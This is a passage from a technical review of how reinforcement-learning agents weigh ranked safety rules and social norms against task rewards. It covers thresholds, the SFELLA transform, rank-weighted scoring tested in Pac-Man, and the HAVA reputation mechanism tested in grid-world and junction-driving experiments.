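where C is the threshold. With C at −0.01, the hall and the garden both count as −0.01, and the robot takes the hall because of its higher task return. The route past the child still counts as −0.2, so the robot rejects it. Neufeld had set C to 0, which makes the ranking strict because violation values are never positive. Like the limits on expected harm in the previous section, a threshold gives the robot no reason to be safer than it requires.

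Smith and colleagues prefer a smooth curve to a cut-off. Their most successful formula, SFELLA, transforms the value x of each objective before adding them up:

- ln(x + 1), if x is above zero
- 1 − exp(−x), if x is zero or below

Under this formula, losses grow very quickly and gains very slowly, so a task gain can offset a small safety breach but in effect never a large one. A gain of 0.11 is enough to offset a loss of 0.1 on a safety objective, but a loss of 2 requires a gain of about 594, and a loss of 3 requires nearly 200 million.

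They compared SFELLA with a thresholded ranking in four small grid worlds. In one, the agent delivers bottles that break if it drops them, and SFELLA averaged 5.57 during training against 2.55 for the thresholded method. Their scores were close in the other three worlds, and after training the two methods performed almost equally in all four. SFELLA still performed well when the researchers multiplied the task reward by 100. But when they multiplied the safety reward by 100 in the bottle world, SFELLA's score fell to −4.33 and the thresholded method's to −0.21. A designer who uses such a curve has to choose the units of harm carefully.

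Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler soften the ranks themselves. They score each trained policy by

return / highest possible return + Σ bʷ × compliance

where w is the rank of a rule, with higher numbers for more important rules, and compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks the rule. The base b sets how strict the ranking is. Suppose one policy complies with the top rule (rank 2) 100% of the time and with the lower rule (rank 1) 20% of the time, while another manages 99% and 95%. With b at 10 and equal returns, the rules contribute 102 points for the first policy and 108.5 for the second, so the second wins. Above 75, the first wins because of its 1% lead on the top rule. A search program tries out penalties, trains agents with them and keeps the penalties that lead to the best score, so no one has to compute every policy.

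This made a larger Pac-Man game feasible, with two ghosts and 55 pieces of food. For the results in the table, the researchers used a deep Q-network or PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

| Rules | Method | Breaches per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Q-network | – | 84% | 1,490 |
| Eat no ghosts | Q-network | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts except blue ones | Q-network | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
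| Eat a ghost before scoring 100 | PPO | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Eat a ghost before scoring 100; otherwise eat none | PPO | 0.036; 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| The same two rules | Q-network | 0.41; 0.09 | 18% | 44 |

Without rules, the agent ate 3.7 ghosts per game. The ban on eating ghosts almost eliminated this. The agent's score fell by 621 points, less than the 742 those ghosts were worth, because it won more games. When the two rules conflicted, the PPO agent ate about one ghost per game, the minimum needed to satisfy the more important rule. The Q-network trained with the same penalties failed to satisfy that rule in 41% of games and hardly ever won. Even the right weights don't guarantee that an agent will follow the rules if it can't find the best policy for those weights.

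The researchers also varied b for a set of rules that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early but allowed him to eat only blue ones. A stricter ranking reduced breaches of the first rule only slightly and led to many more breaches of the second.

Making the ranking less strict brings back some of the weighing it was meant to remove. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recalls Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot has to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. Its makers have strengthened the law that it must protect itself, and the order to fetch the selenium is weak, so self-protection and obedience balance and the robot circles the selenium endlessly.

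### A reputation that falls and recovers

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, rank only two groups of rules. Safety and legal rules are mandatory, and the system replaces any action that breaks them with the closest permitted one. Social norms, which a model learns from examples of human behaviour, may give way. Breaking them lowers the agent's reputation w, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies its task reward. Some of the driving rewards described earlier also multiply progress by safety factors, but a reputation carries over from one step to the next:

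new w = min(w + α × (eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ)

Here δ is 1 if the latest action complied with all the norms and lower if it didn't, and α sets how quickly a reputation recovers after a violation. When the task reward is negative, the system multiplies it by 2 − w instead, so a bad reputation makes losses larger.

Suppose the household robot earns 10 points for each minute of cleaning, and α is 10. It vacuums beside someone who is on the phone, a breach that sets its reputation to 0, and then behaves well:

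| Minute | Reputation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute later | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 minutes later | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 3 minutes later | 0.134 | 1.34 |
| 4 minutes later | 1 | 10 |

The robot loses about 38.5 points for the breach. Unlike a fixed penalty, this loss would double if the family doubled the reward for cleaning. But a robot that has finished its chores has no reward left to lose, so its reputation no longer gives it a reason to be polite.

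Varys and colleagues first calculated returns in a grid world where the agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal and should keep off the lawn:

| α | Across the lawn | Over part of the lawn | Around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.2 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

If forgiveness is quick, the agent can cross the lawn and recover its reputation before it reaches the goal, so the polite route is best only when forgiveness is slow.

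They then trained a simulated car to cross a busy junction, choosing its speed about ten times a second. Simulated human drivers took between 217 and 225 steps. With α at 0.1, which makes recovery from a serious breach take 45 steps, the car averaged 225 steps, and a statistical test found no significant difference between its driving and theirs. With α at 0.5 or 10, it took about 200 steps, too fast to be mistaken for a simulated human driver. With only the mandatory rules, the car took 150 steps and accelerated aggressively. With only the learned norms, it took about 160 and drove into the junction without giving way.

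The comparison supports using both kinds of rule, although it covers only one junction and its "human" drivers came from the same traffic model that enforced the safety rules. Varys and colleagues also acknowledge that HAVA can't distinguish polite conduct from rude conduct if both are legal and appear in the examples. For example, if the family's previous helper always vacuumed during phone calls, the robot would learn to treat that as polite.
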